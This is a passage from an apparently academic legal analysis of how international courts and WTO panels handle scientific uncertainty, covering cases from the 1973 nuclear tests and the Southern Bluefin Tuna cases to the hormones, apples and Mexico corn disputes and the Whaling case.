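France carried out its 1973 tests and another series in 1974. It also withdrew its declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction. During 1974, however, its president and ministers publicly announced that that year's series would be the last in the atmosphere. In December the International Court of Justice (1974) held, by nine votes to six, that those statements legally bound France. Australia and New Zealand had therefore obtained what they wanted, and nothing remained to decide. The Court never ruled on whether the fallout was dangerous or the tests unlawful.

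The Court's 1974 judgment allowed New Zealand to ask it to examine the situation again if the basis of the judgment were ever affected. New Zealand did so in August 1995, after France announced a final series of underground tests in the Pacific. It argued that the rock under the atoll might leak radioactive material into the sea and that France had to assess this risk before testing. The Court dismissed the request by twelve votes to three, reasoning that the 1974 judgment dealt with atmospheric tests, so underground ones could not affect its basis. It therefore did not consider the evidence about leaks. France carried out six tests and stopped in January 1996.

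The effect of the 1973 order is hard to judge. France ignored it, then stopped testing in the atmosphere about fifteen months later, but French officials said this was because their programme was ready to move underground. The case and the protests around it probably made a public promise more attractive to France. That promise gave Australia and New Zealand a binding commitment, which is more than the order had given them, but it covered only atmospheric testing, which France was giving up.

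### How many tuna

Southern bluefin tuna is a long-lived fish that sells for high prices in Japan. Under a 1993 convention, Australia, Japan and New Zealand manage it through a joint commission that decides unanimously. The last total catch they had agreed on was 11,750 tonnes a year, of which Japan had 6,065, Australia 5,265 and New Zealand 420.

Japan wanted a larger total. Its scientists thought the stock was recovering and could meet the commission's target of returning to its 1980 level by 2020, while Australian and New Zealand scientists were much less hopeful. Japan proposed to reduce the uncertainty by catching more fish in places and seasons that the fleets had neglected, to find out how many were there. When Australia and New Zealand refused, Japan went ahead alone. Serdy (2016) describes the programme as unilateral fishing above Japan's last agreed allocation. Japan caught about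 1,460 tonnes under the programme in 1998 and planned to catch roughly 2,000 in 1999.

The experiment posed the same problem as the unfinished dams on the Danube, because the only way to get the data was to take the risk. Australia and New Zealand thought the experiment was too dangerous for a depleted stock, while Japan thought that without it nobody would know how depleted the stock was.

Australia and New Zealand went to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) on 30 July 1999 and received an order four weeks later. According to the tribunal's *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases* (1999), the hearing lasted three days. The two countries called John Beddington of Imperial College London as an expert, and Japan's lawyer cross-examined him. Japan argued that the dispute concerned the 1993 convention, not the law of the sea. If the judges rejected that argument, Japan wanted six months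 of negotiations, with any remaining differences going to a panel of independent scientists.

According to the tribunal's press release, *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases (Provisional Measures)*, the parties agreed that the stock was severely depleted. The tribunal found scientific uncertainty about what would conserve it, and said the parties should therefore act "with prudence and caution" to prevent serious harm. The order also acknowledges that the tribunal "cannot conclusively assess the scientific evidence presented by the parties". UNCLOS Debate's *UNCLOS ITLOS tribunal has applied precautionary principle before* quotes this line as a complaint, and describes precaution in the law of the sea as disturbing because it could harm trade and innovation.

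The tribunal then limited each country to its last agreed quota. A country could fish experimentally only if the others consented or if it counted the catch against that quota. The three governments had already agreed on the quotas, so the judges did not have to choose a stock forecast. The tribunal did not describe its reasoning as "precautionary", though Judge Treves wrote in a separate opinion that a precautionary approach is inherent in the idea of provisional measures.

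The order lasted a little over eleven months. On 4 August 2000, the arbitral tribunal deciding the main case held by four votes to one that it had no jurisdiction, because it read the 1993 convention as ruling out compulsory litigation unless all the parties consented. It revoked the ITLOS order. Every applicant for a temporary order runs this risk, and the easier a court makes it to meet the first condition, apparent jurisdiction, the more often a tribunal will later find that it has no jurisdiction.

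In 2006, a review of Japanese fish markets suggested that Japan's fleet had for years caught far more southern bluefin tuna than it had reported, and the commission cut Japan's quota to 3,000 tonnes. Scientists on both sides in 1999 had used catch reports in their forecasts. Holding everyone to the old quota depended on honest catch reports rather than on those forecasts, and neither the judges nor the rival scientists could check the reports in four weeks.

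### Prudence and caution without a halt

Two years later, in *The MOX Plant Case* (2001), Ireland asked ITLOS to order Britain to suspend its 3 October authorisation of a plant at Sellafield, or at least prevent the plant from starting, and to stop shipments of radioactive material connected with it. The plant would make fuel from mixed uranium and plutonium oxides, known as MOX, and was due to start around 20 December. Ireland argued that bringing plutonium into the plant would be practically irreversible, and that precaution required Britain to show that no harm would follow. Britain replied that the discharges would be tiny and that Ireland had offered no proof of serious harm.

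The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea refused to stop the plant. It found no urgency in the short period before the arbitral tribunal took over, and noted Britain's assurance that the plant would cause no extra sea shipments before the following summer. But it held that "prudence and caution" required the two countries to co-operate. It unanimously ordered them to exchange information about the possible consequences for the Irish Sea, monitor the risks, and devise measures against pollution as appropriate. Greenpeace's *United Nations tribunal judgement should stop UK plutonium MOX plant* (2001) quoted the order, although the order did not require Britain to stop the plant.

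The same phrase led to a catch limit in 1999 but only to an exchange of information in 2001. The difference seems to lie in what the parties accepted. In the tuna cases, both sides agreed that serious damage had already happened, and the fishing that might worsen it was under way. Ireland and Britain did not agree that the plant had caused any damage, and there was no earlier limit to fall back on. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Anderson*, Anderson (2001) agreed that the case was not urgent, but thought that the order prescribed too much and that its findings on serious harm did not go far enough.

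The main case never reached a judgment. The arbitral tribunal suspended it in 2003 because the European Union's court might have jurisdiction over the dispute. That court held in 2006 that Ireland had breached EU law by suing Britain elsewhere. Britain closed the plant in 2011 after it had produced a small fraction of the planned fuel.

ITLOS made fuller use of co-operation in 2003. Malaysia complained that Singapore was extending its coastline into the narrow strait between them without properly studying the effects, and asked for the work to stop in some areas. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (2003) found that the work might harm the marine environment and that nobody had assessed this adequately. It unanimously ordered the two states to set up a group of independent experts, on agreed terms, to report on the effects within a year and propose remedies. In the meantime,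 it ordered Singapore not to carry out the work in ways that might cause irreparable prejudice to Malaysia's rights or serious harm to the environment.

The experts reported that the work was causing some problems, and in April 2005 the two governments signed a settlement that drew on their findings. The order succeeded partly because it had experts chosen by both sides produce the missing evidence within a fixed time. Temporary measures under an AI agreement could use the same approach. But this case had advantages that other disputes lack, because experts can measure currents and sediment in a strait, and Singapore could keep building while they did so.

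In 2006 Argentina asked the International Court of Justice to order Uruguay to suspend construction of the pulp mills on the Uruguayan bank until judgment, and the Court refused by fourteen votes to one. Building the mills did not itself pollute the river, they would not begin operating until the following year at the earliest, and Argentina had offered no evidence that their pollution would do irreparable damage. Argentina feared that once the mills were built, no court would order Uruguay to dismantle them. The Court answered that Uruguay was building at its own risk and would have to bear the consequences if it lost.

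This is much stricter than in 1973, when it was enough that scientific reports did not exclude damage. Part of the difference is timing, because France might have carried out another test immediately and fallout from earlier tests had already reached Australia. The Court's answer about risk is also weaker than it sounds, because judges are likely to hesitate before closing a factory on which a government has spent years and a great deal of money. In 2010, the Court found that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties but did not require it to close the mill.

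In the same case, Uruguay asked the Court to order Argentina to clear Argentine protesters who were blocking roads and bridges across the border. The Court refused in January 2007, also by fourteen votes to one, because construction had continued despite the blockades and the protesters had not caused the harm that Uruguay said was imminent.

### The threshold in the genocide cases

The most important recent orders concern genocide, for which the International Court of Justice requires the most proof in a final judgment. In November 2019 The Gambia accused Myanmar of genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and asked for urgent protection. Myanmar argued that such a serious accusation required evidence of intent to destroy the group even at this stage. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2020), the Court disagreed, holding that the gravity of the charge did not oblige it to decide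 on genocidal intent before protecting the rights at stake. Relying heavily on UN fact-finding reports, it concluded that the Rohingya's right to protection was plausible and that they remained in real danger.

The order was unanimous and imposed four measures, which *UN court's emergency measures in Rohingya case* sets out. Myanmar had to take all steps within its power to prevent genocidal acts, ensure its forces committed none, preserve evidence, and report to the Court on what it was doing. The reports were due every six months, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*, and became public only recently.

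In its final judgment in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), issued on 19 November 2026, the International Court of Justice examined whether genocidal intent was the only reasonable inference from Myanmar's conduct. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026) reports that nine judges were "fully convinced" that it was, while six thought forced displacement or collective punishment might also explain what the army did. A claim that every judge found plausible in 2020 thus persuaded only nine of fifteen when it had to meet the full standard, though the comparison is imperfect because many of the judges had changed.

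The Court applied the same lower threshold in South Africa's case against Israel over Gaza. In January 2024 it found that at least some of the rights South Africa claimed for Palestinians in Gaza were plausible, and ordered Israel to prevent genocidal acts and let in humanitarian aid. Joan Donoghue, who presided over the Court at the time, later explained in a BBC interview that it had decided Palestinians had a plausible right to protection from genocide, correcting many reports that it had found it plausible that Israel was committing genocide. In practice the two questions are hard to separate, because a court has no need to protect a right that nobody threatens, and the judges did look at evidence of what was happening.

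The Court made two more orders that year. The second of these, in May, told Israel to halt its offensive in Rafah, but the parties interpreted its wording differently. Xinhua's *South Africa submits dossier to ICJ over Israel's non-compliance with provisional measures* (2026) reports that South Africa sent the Court new evidence of alleged breaches on 25 August 2026. A committee of judges examines such material and may recommend action to the full Court, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *South Africa says Israel failed to comply with ICJ orders*. allAfrica's *Israel Has Until 2029 to Answer South Africa's Genocide Case* (2026) reports that South Africa's next written argument is due in November 2027 and Israel's reply in May 2029. The first temporary order will therefore be more than five years old before the judges decide whether the facts behind it amount to genocide.

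### Why less proof is enough

Judges usually justify the lower threshold by saying that an interim order does not decide the case. The Court wrote in 1973 that its order did not prejudge whether it had jurisdiction or who was right. A court can also change an interim order if the facts change. But if judges wrongly refuse one, the right it would have protected may be lost before they can rule on it.

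That last argument is stronger than the one about shortness. If poisoning a river is nineteen times as bad as closing a factory permanently, closure makes sense once the chance of poisoning reaches 5 per cent. A two-year order might do a tenth as much harm as permanent closure, which would lower the threshold to about half of one per cent if the order prevented as much poisoning. But it prevents only the poisoning that would have begun in those two years. If the danger is spread evenly over twenty years, that is about a tenth of it, and the threshold returns to about 5 per cent. So an order's shortness alone is no reason to ask for less evidence.

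An interim order makes more sense when the court will know more at the end than at the beginning, as in Malaysia's case, or when a brief delay in acting does permanent damage. Ireland tried to make the second argument about plutonium. An order lasting five years or more while the parties exchange written arguments also needs a better justification than one lasting eleven months, because it is much more like a final judgment.

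One fair objection is that applicants can use the low threshold to win what they could not win at trial. Five years of delay would kill many projects, and the Court does not normally make a losing applicant pay for the delay. The main protection against this is that applicants must show urgency and irreparable harm. Judges seem to take these requirements seriously when a project is involved, since Finland, Ireland and Argentina all failed to get a halt.

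Compliance has been poor where a government saw a vital interest in continuing. France continued its nuclear tests, and Arizona executed LaGrand within hours of the order. According to IIMM's *ICJ*, a page by the UN's investigators for Myanmar, the Court found in 2026 that Myanmar had breached the 2020 order to preserve evidence. The finding came almost seven years after the order, too late to recover any lost evidence. Breaching an order can still count against a state later. EJIL: Talk!'s *Reparation for the Rohingya* (2026) notes that the Court used to presume that a state would not repeat its wrongdoing, and in practice dropped that presumption only for governments that had openly defied its provisional measures.

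Orders can also prompt the states that a court most needs to restrain to withdraw from its jurisdiction. France left the Court's compulsory jurisdiction within seven months of the 1973 order. In 2005, after losing a similar case to Mexico, the United States withdrew from the protocol that had let Germany sue it over LaGrand.

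## Food-safety bans and the demand for a risk assessment

A government can ban an imported food it fears without a court order, so the exporting country has to bring the case. The SPS Agreement, in force since 1995, governs these disputes at the WTO. Panels that apply it decide whether the government has a scientific assessment that reasonably supports the ban, not whether the food is dangerous.

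Suppose Lowland imports bottled water from Upland's river and bans it because of the solvent. Lowland would need qualified scientists to assess the risk from this solvent in this water, but it would not have to prove that the water will become unsafe. It could rely on its own model even if the panel found Upland's more convincing. It might also be able to rely on Upland's estimate of 5 per cent, because an importing state may choose how much risk to accept, including none.

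### The four articles

Under the basic rule in Article 2.2, a government may apply a health measure only as far as necessary, must base it on scientific principles, and may not keep it "without sufficient scientific evidence" unless Article 5.7 allows it. The Appellate Body reads "sufficient" as requiring a rational relationship between the measure and the evidence, which panels judge case by case.

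Article 3.3 lets governments set stricter protections than international standards, which for food come from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a joint body of two UN agencies. In a 1998 dispute over Australian restrictions on salmon, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a government may even aim for zero risk. Article 3.3 seems to offer two ways to qualify, a "scientific justification" or a level of protection chosen under Article 5. In *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), the Appellate Body held that both require a risk assessment. It also held that departing from a Codex standard does not shift the burden of proof. The exporting country must first make a *prima facie* case, one strong enough to win if unanswered.

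Under Article 5.1, governments must base their measures on a risk assessment "as appropriate to the circumstances". The treaty defines this as evaluating the "potential" for harm from additives, toxins and contaminants in food, or the "likelihood" that pests and diseases will enter the country and spread. The Appellate Body took "potential" to mean possibility, which is easier to show than probability, so scientists assessing food safety do not need to put a number on the risk. A government can also rely on an assessment by another country or an international body.

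Article 5.7 is for cases where the evidence is too thin for an assessment. It allows a provisional measure on four conditions, and a government that fails one of them loses:

1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient for an adequate risk assessment.
2. The government bases the measure on the pertinent information it does have, and that information gives some indication of a risk.
3. It seeks the further information needed for a more objective assessment. It should be able to identify what is missing and how it means to find out, but it does not have to guarantee results.
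4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable period, which depends partly on how hard the information is to get.

Japan failed the fourth condition in 1999, in a dispute over its requirement for separate pest-control tests on each variety of imported fruit. It had not reviewed the requirement in the four years since the agreement took effect, and the missing information would have been fairly easy to collect. An AI agreement could set similar conditions for restrictions on dangers that nobody can yet assess.

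### Hormones in beef

In the 1980s the European Communities (EC), as the EU was then known at the WTO, banned the use of growth hormones in cattle and imports of meat from treated animals. The United States and Canada challenged the ban as it applied to six hormones, three natural and three synthetic. A panel ruled against the EC in 1997, and in January 1998 the Appellate Body upheld that result but rejected much of the panel's reasoning.

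One error concerned the size of the risk. The panel seemed to want a "scientifically identified risk" and had dismissed an expert's estimate that lay between zero and one in a million. The Appellate Body found that the treaty sets no minimum size. But it agreed with the panel that a government cannot base a risk assessment on "theoretical uncertainty", the doubt that remains because science can never establish with certainty that a substance will never harm anyone. The risk has to be ascertainable, which means that a risk of any size needs evidence beyond the fact that nobody has ruled it out.

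The Appellate Body also gave governments more room than the panel had when scientists disagree. It said a risk assessment may include both mainstream and dissenting views, and a government may act in good faith on a divergent opinion from "qualified and respected sources". It thought this especially reasonable where the risk is life-threatening. A government defending its ban therefore doesn't need most scientists on its side. The International Court of Justice, by contrast, has tended to count doubts among a state's own scientists against that state, as it did with Hungary.

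Even so, the EC lost. Most of the studies it relied on had concluded that the hormones were safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice. Others, including monographs by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, showed that hormones of these kinds could cause cancer. The Appellate Body found these studies relevant but not specific enough, because they had not examined the residues left in meat from treated cattle.

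The figure that best supported the EC's case came from George Lucier, one of the scientists advising the panel. He told a meeting in February 1997 that about 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer. He said perhaps several thousand of those cases were related to oestrogens from outside the body, and estimated that one came from eating meat in which oestrogen had been used as a growth promoter. The Appellate Body calculated that a rate of one in a million would mean up to 371 people getting cancer in an EU of 371 million. Half that figure would be closer, because Lucier was talking only about women. The Appellate Body also found that the panel had misread his estimate as covering all the oestrogen in treated meat, when it covered only the small part added to make cattle grow, but it considered this an honest mistake.

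The estimate still did not justify the ban, because of its source rather than its size. Lucier had not carried out or supervised any study of hormone residues in meat, and the Appellate Body held that his single opinion could not overturn the studies that had specifically examined those residues. If a proper study of residues had found a risk of one in a million, the EC would probably have met Article 5.1, because it was free to refuse any added risk of cancer.

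The EC also argued that some farmers would misuse the hormones and that inspectors would struggle to catch them. The panel had excluded these risks as a matter of policy, but the Appellate Body reversed it, holding that an assessment covers risk in the world "where people live and work and die". This may have been the EC's strongest argument, but nobody had done the research to support it. The only systematic discussion of misuse, in a conference paper, offered a framework for studying the problem but did not investigate any actual cases.

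No Codex standard existed for the sixth hormone, melengestrol acetate. The United States and Canada said the material they knew of was confidential and declined to submit any of it. The EC objected, but the Appellate Body upheld the finding that the EC had no risk assessment for this hormone. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain could rely on inference because Albania controlled the evidence. The EC received no similar help, although its opponents said they knew of relevant data.

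Finally, the EC invoked the precautionary principle, which it called a rule of customary law. The Appellate Body declined to decide whether it was. It held that the principle could not override Article 5.1, but that Articles 3.3 and 5.7 reflect it. It also held that panels should remember that responsible governments often act cautiously when people might die. The EC had told the panel that it was not relying on Article 5.7, since its ban was permanent.

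The EC kept the ban, and in 1999 WTO arbitrators allowed the United States and Canada to retaliate by suspending trade concessions, worth 116.8 million US dollars a year for the United States and 11.3 million Canadian dollars a year for Canada.

### Uncertain is not the same as insufficient

Japan invoked Article 5.7 as a fallback when the United States challenged its rules on imported apples. The rules were meant to keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease of apple and pear trees. Japan accepted American apples only from disease-free orchards surrounded by a 500-metre buffer zone, and required at least three inspections a year. A panel found that ripe apples without symptoms were unlikely to carry the disease, and that the rules were "clearly disproportionate" to the risk.

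Japan replied that unripe or infected apples might enter the country through mistakes or smuggling. The experts called that risk small or debatable, and there was no evidence that any such apples had ever reached Japan from the United States. The WTO's Appellate Body held in 2003 that Japan had to substantiate this fear because it had raised it.

Japan argued that Article 5.7 covered both "new uncertainty", which arises when somebody identifies a new risk, and "unresolved uncertainty", which remains when scientists have studied a risk at length without settling it. It placed fire blight in the second group. The Appellate Body answered that the article refers to insufficient evidence, not uncertainty, and that "the two concepts are not interchangeable". Evidence is insufficient when its quantity or quality does not allow an adequate risk assessment. Some 200 years of studies and practical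 experience with fire blight had produced enough evidence for one.

In the river dispute, if nobody knows how often the factory's new filter breaks, the evidence is insufficient, and Lowland could ban the bottled water provisionally while it waits for tests. But each team of hydrologists has a working model of the mud and can produce an assessment, so the evidence on that question is sufficient even though the answer is deeply uncertain. Article 5.1 would then require Lowland to rely on one of the assessments. That is not necessarily bad for Lowland, because it could pick the pessimistic one and would not have to keep reviewing the ban.

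Prevost (2005) notes that this was the first ruling on what triggers Article 5.7. The ruling was less strict than it sounds, because the Appellate Body accepted that evidence can be insufficient even when there is plenty of research, if none of it has produced reliable results. Japan lost on the facts because the panel's experts had expressed strong and growing confidence in the studies.

Japan's own risk assessment, from 1999, failed as well. It covered many plants that could carry fire blight and did not separate out the risk from apple fruit. It discussed whether the disease could enter through apples but did not properly evaluate how probable that was, although the treaty requires an evaluation of "likelihood" for plant diseases. It also examined only the rules Japan already applied, not others that might work. Japan eased its rules in 2005, after a second panel found that its first revision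 was not enough.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The United States, Canada and Argentina brought the next large case, against the EC's handling of genetically modified crops. According to a case summary in the WTO's *EC*, they challenged a general halt on approvals, delays to particular products, and individual member states' bans on products the EC had already approved. The panel issued its report of nearly a thousand pages in September 2006, and nobody appealed.

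The panel found that the EC had stopped approving new products between 1999 and 2003. According to InforMEA, the panel did not treat this halt as a health measure itself, so the EC did not have to support it with a risk assessment. The EC lost because the halt caused "undue delay" in its approval procedure. The panel reasoned that limited or evolving science does not by itself justify putting off a decision. A government that lacks evidence must still decide, but it can refuse approval or approve with conditions, and it can use Article 5.7 if it qualifies.

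The national bans failed because the member states had no risk assessments of their own that met Article 5.1, and they could not use Article 5.7, which applies only when there is too little evidence for such an assessment. *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, from the American Society of International Law, explains that the EC's own scientific committees had already evaluated the products, which showed that there was enough evidence. The panel did not rule on whether genetically modified crops are safe.

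It also refused to take account of the Cartagena Protocol, a UN treaty on trade in living modified organisms that expressly allows precautionary decisions, because not all WTO members had joined the protocol. A state that wants a more cautious rule can't count on a tribunal applying one from a treaty its opponent hasn't accepted.

### When earlier science stops being enough

The EC commissioned new research on the hormones it had banned. In 2003 it adopted a new directive that permanently banned meat from cattle treated with one of them, oestradiol-17β, and, under Article 5.7, provisionally banned meat from cattle treated with the other five. It then argued that the United States and Canada had to stop retaliating.

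An international committee of experts had already assessed the risks of all five hormones, so the evidence must once have been sufficient for a risk assessment. To justify the provisional ban, the EC had to explain how that evidence had become insufficient. The panel held that this could happen only if a "critical mass" of new evidence called into question the "fundamental precepts" of earlier knowledge.

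In the WTO's *United States – Continued Suspension* (2008), the Appellate Body rejected the panel's test as too demanding. It described scientific change as a spectrum, from research that adds detail without changing existing conclusions to rare revolutions in a field. A government cannot declare the evidence insufficient merely because more research is possible, but the panel's test came close to requiring a revolution. The Appellate Body held that a government may act provisionally when new evidence from a "qualified and respected source" casts doubt on whether the older evidence still allows a sufficiently objective assessment. The new evidence doesn't have to replace the old or be enough for a new assessment.

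The main example was a 1994 study by Klein and colleagues, who had developed a test for oestradiol about a hundred times more sensitive than the usual ones. The study suggested that children before puberty produce much less of the hormone than scientists had thought. If so, a given residue in beef would raise a child's level by a larger proportion. One expert called the new method a "quantum leap". Another, Alan Boobis, replied that nobody had adequately validated it and that later studies had found higher levels than Klein's, though he accepted that boys' levels were probably lower than scientists had thought.

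The panel had set the study aside, partly because it measured only oestradiol and the provisional ban concerned the other five hormones. The Appellate Body thought the panel should have looked further, because the EC's scientists had used the lower natural levels to argue that no safe dose could be set for any of the six. But it made no finding on whether the provisional ban met Article 5.7, because the panel's analysis had so many flaws and the facts were so disputed. The flaws included the "critical mass" test, a mistake about the burden of proof, and the panel's use of two experts whose affiliations compromised its impartiality.

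This ruling is hard to reconcile with the one on apples. The Appellate Body repeated that scientific controversy alone does not make evidence insufficient. But a government may now be able to impose a provisional ban if a respected scientist questions whether the existing evidence can support a conclusion, and a determined government can usually find such a scientist. The other three conditions now matter more, because they stop a provisional ban from becoming permanent. The Appellate Body called insufficiency a "transitory" state, lasting only until the government obtains the information it needs.

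The Appellate Body also found that a government's chosen level of protection can affect whether the evidence is sufficient. This was a partial disagreement with the panels in this case and the crops case, which had thought the two were unrelated. A government that wants more protection than Codex offers may need to ask questions that the international experts never studied, although it cannot choose the answers to suit its preferences.

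The United States and the EU settled the hormone dispute in 2009. The EU agreed to import more beef from untreated cattle and kept its ban.

### Radioactive fish

After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, South Korea restricted food from Japan. By 2013 it had banned 28 kinds of seafood from eight prefectures and required additional tests on other Japanese food if inspectors found traces of caesium or iodine. Japan complained to the WTO in 2015, arguing that the measures restricted trade more than necessary, contrary to Article 5.6, and discriminated against Japan, contrary to Article 2.3. It did not claim that they lacked a scientific basis.

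To decide whether a restriction goes further than necessary, a panel needs to know what level of protection the government wants. Korea's had three parts, only the last of them numerical (Canon Institute for Global Studies, 2019). It wanted radioactivity in food to stay at the levels found in the ordinary environment, to be as low as reasonably achievable, and to expose consumers to no more than 1 millisievert a year.

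Japan proposed a simpler rule, under which Korea would test fish for caesium and reject any above 100 becquerels per kilogram. At that limit, an adult would have to eat about 770 kilograms of fish a year to receive 1 millisievert from caesium alone, using the standard conversion for caesium-137. According to the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, Japan claimed that Korea's additional tests took six weeks and added about 50 per cent to export costs.

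The panel reported in February 2018. According to SeafoodSource's *WTO Appellate Body upholds Korean restrictions on Japanese food imports*, the panel accepted some of the restrictions as Korea first adopted them, but found that Korea had broken the rules by keeping them. It found that Korea did not need a ban because Japan's testing would keep the dose below 1 millisievert. It also found discrimination, because Japanese fish contained no more radioactivity than fish that Korea allowed in from elsewhere.

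The Appellate Body reversed both findings in April 2019. *Fishy SPS Measures?* (Brewster and Fischer 2021) describes Korea's victory as procedural. The panel had accepted all three parts of Korea's level of protection but tested Japan's alternative against only the numerical one. On discrimination, the panel had compared the radioactivity in fish already caught, but it should also have considered conditions in Japan that might contaminate food later, such as the damaged plant and the sea around it. The discrimination ruling gives some weight to future harm, because a government may treat two countries differently when their products test the same today but one has a greater potential for contamination.

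The Appellate Body did not decide whether caesium testing would satisfy all three parts, so Korea's ban stayed in place without a ruling that it was justified. The panel had also found that Korea did not meet the conditions of Article 5.7, but the Appellate Body set that finding aside because Japan had made no claim under the article. A government that describes its goal partly in words, such as "as low as reasonably achievable", seems harder to beat than one that commits to a number. That may be fair, since people care about more than the radiation dose, but it also gives governments a reason to be vague.

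### Mexico's corn

The most recent case arose under the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, whose food-safety chapter has rules much like those of the WTO's SPS Agreement. In February 2023 Mexico banned genetically modified corn in tortillas and dough, and told its agencies to phase it out of other food and animal feed. The United States requested a panel, and on 20 December 2024 the panel ruled in its favour on every claim.

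Mexico's main health argument was that Mexicans eat far more corn than most people, much of it lightly processed, so an assessment based on diets elsewhere might understate the risk from the corn or from residues of the weedkiller glyphosate. This is a reasonable point, similar to the EC's about children, but Mexico had not turned it into a risk assessment. It relied on a collection of scientific literature, which the panel found did not evaluate the risk from the corn that Mexicans eat. Mexico also wanted to protect its native varieties of maize and the indigenous communities that grow them. The panel accepted that these concerns were genuine and suggested that Mexico pursue them through a proper assessment, but held that they did not justify the measures.

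Mexico withdrew the restrictions in February 2025. The following month it amended its constitution to ban the planting of genetically modified corn, which was not at issue in the dispute over imports.

### Do the rules penalise caution?

Islam (2021), in *The Sanitary and Phytosanitary Agreement of the World Trade Organization*, argues that the agreement treats scientific evidence as conclusive and ignores the inherent limits of science. A government has to present its concern in a form that risk assessors recognise, which is easier for a toxin with a known dose than for a slow or diffuse harm.

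The formal rules are less biased towards numbers than this criticism suggests. The Appellate Body has refused to require a minimum level of risk, a quantified risk or the support of most scientists, at least for food. The narrower complaint about specificity is harder to answer. The EC had evidence that hormones can cause cancer and Mexico had evidence about diet, but each lost because nobody had studied the exact exposure at issue. Such studies are expensive and take years, and the companies that sell a product often hold the best data. The problem is worse for new products, although Article 5.7 is meant to fill that gap. The EC did not rely on it in 1998, and nobody knows whether its later attempt to do so would have succeeded.

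Defenders of the rules reply that without them, a government could defend any ban as a precaution. Their best example is Japan's restrictions on imported apples, because two centuries of experience had produced no good evidence of the danger, yet Japan could still describe it as unresolved. If theoretical uncertainty were enough to justify a ban, no exporter could ever win a challenge. The rule that it is not enough serves the same purpose in trade law as the requirement of a proven peril did in the Danube case.

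This reply explains why some evidence is necessary, but governments acting in good faith can also lose under the rules. In the hormone case, the Appellate Body overturned a finding that the EC's ban was a disguised restriction on trade, accepting that European worries about hormones were real, but it still ruled against the ban. The panel in Mexico's case also ruled against the ban while acknowledging the government's good faith. Preventing disguised protection is therefore only part of the rules' purpose. They also make an honest government do the research before it imposes costs on others, which is easier to defend when the research is possible and affordable.

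*Science in the Process of Risk Regulation under the WTO Agreement* takes a position between the two. It defends the Appellate Body's approach as "rather sensitive" to the difficulties, but questions the tests for whether evidence is sufficient, because they may impair a government's right to choose its own level of protection. This objection is strongest against the apples ruling. If a government may choose zero risk, it is odd that others decide when the evidence is good enough to act on. The 2008 ruling partly addressed this by letting a government's choice of a higher level of protection affect what it needs to know.

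## Judging how a government decided

A tribunal that requires a risk assessment from a government still has to decide how closely to review it. If the judges ask whether the assessment is right, they have to settle the science themselves. Tribunals often avoid this by asking whether the government had respectable evidence and reasoned from it coherently. Under this lighter standard of review, judges in the river dispute would not have to decide whether the mud traps the solvent.

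### What a trade panel may check

The WTO's Appellate Body gave a detailed account of this kind of review in 2008, in the second round of the hormone dispute. One issue was whether the European Communities (EC) had a proper risk assessment for its permanent ban on meat from cattle treated with oestradiol. The EC wanted panels to ask only whether a ban had a "reasonable scientific basis". The Appellate Body had rejected a similarly lenient test in 1998, but it also considered panels "poorly suited" to redoing a government's work from the beginning (*de novo* review).

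The WTO Appellate Body told panels to do four things instead:

1. Identify the science on which the government relied.
2. Check that it comes from a qualified and respected source. It may be a minority view, but it must be rigorous enough to count as legitimate science in its field.
3. Check that the government's reasoning is objective and coherent, and that the evidence sufficiently supports its conclusions.
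4. Check that the results of the assessment "sufficiently warrant" the restriction.

A panel may ask scientists for help with any of these steps, but it is not allowed to decide whether the assessment is correct or ask the scientists whether they would have reached the same conclusion.

The panel in the hormone dispute had overstepped its role. It consulted six scientists, and when they disagreed it sometimes followed the majority and sometimes the opinion it found most specific and best supported. One disagreement was about whether oestradiol damages DNA inside a living body. The EC's scientists thought it could, and that nobody could therefore set a safe dose. Among the panel's experts, Boobis saw no good evidence of such damage in living animals, while Guttenplan pointed to a study that reported mutations in the skin of mice. Cogliano said each side was relying on an assumption, and that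 nobody had shown whether a safe dose existed.

The Appellate Body held that the panel should have started with the EC's own assessment and asked whether the studies cited there supported it. Instead, the panel had "somewhat peremptorily decided what it considered to be the best science". Three of the experts, including Guttenplan, had agreed that the residues posed no appreciable risk of cancer, but the Appellate Body said that deciding that question was not their job or the panel's. It reversed the finding against the ban without ruling that the ban was lawful.

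Cogliano's answer shows why this restraint makes sense. If both governments rely on assumptions that nobody can yet test, judges have no correct answer to find, but they can still check whether a government has stated its assumption and reasoned from it consistently.

### Japan's research whaling

Six years later the International Court of Justice (ICJ) took a similar approach in a whaling case. Since the mid-1980s, the International Whaling Commission has set the catch limit for commercial whaling at zero. But Article VIII of the 1946 whaling convention lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan began a research programme in the Antarctic in 1987, in the first season after the ban applied to it, and killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years. In 2005 it started a larger programme called JARPA II. Australia sued in 2010, arguing that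 the research was commercial whaling in disguise, and New Zealand intervened in the case.

Japan first argued that the judges could intervene only if its decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or in bad faith. Near the end of the hearings, it accepted that the decision had to be objectively reasonable and adopted the Appellate Body's phrase "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence".

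In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice asked whether Japan's whaling programme involved scientific research, and then whether its design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. The court declined to judge the scientific merit of those objectives, or whether Japan had chosen the best way to pursue them. It also disregarded officials' private motives, but held that the research alone had to justify the number of whales killed.

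In the Whaling case, the Court expected Japan, which had issued the permits, to explain the objective basis for its decision. In the earlier Pulp Mills case, the Court had refused to make Uruguay prove that its mill was safe. Japan didn't have to prove that its science was good either, but the Court counted gaps in Japan's explanation against it. In practice, this comes close to giving the defendant part of the burden of proof.

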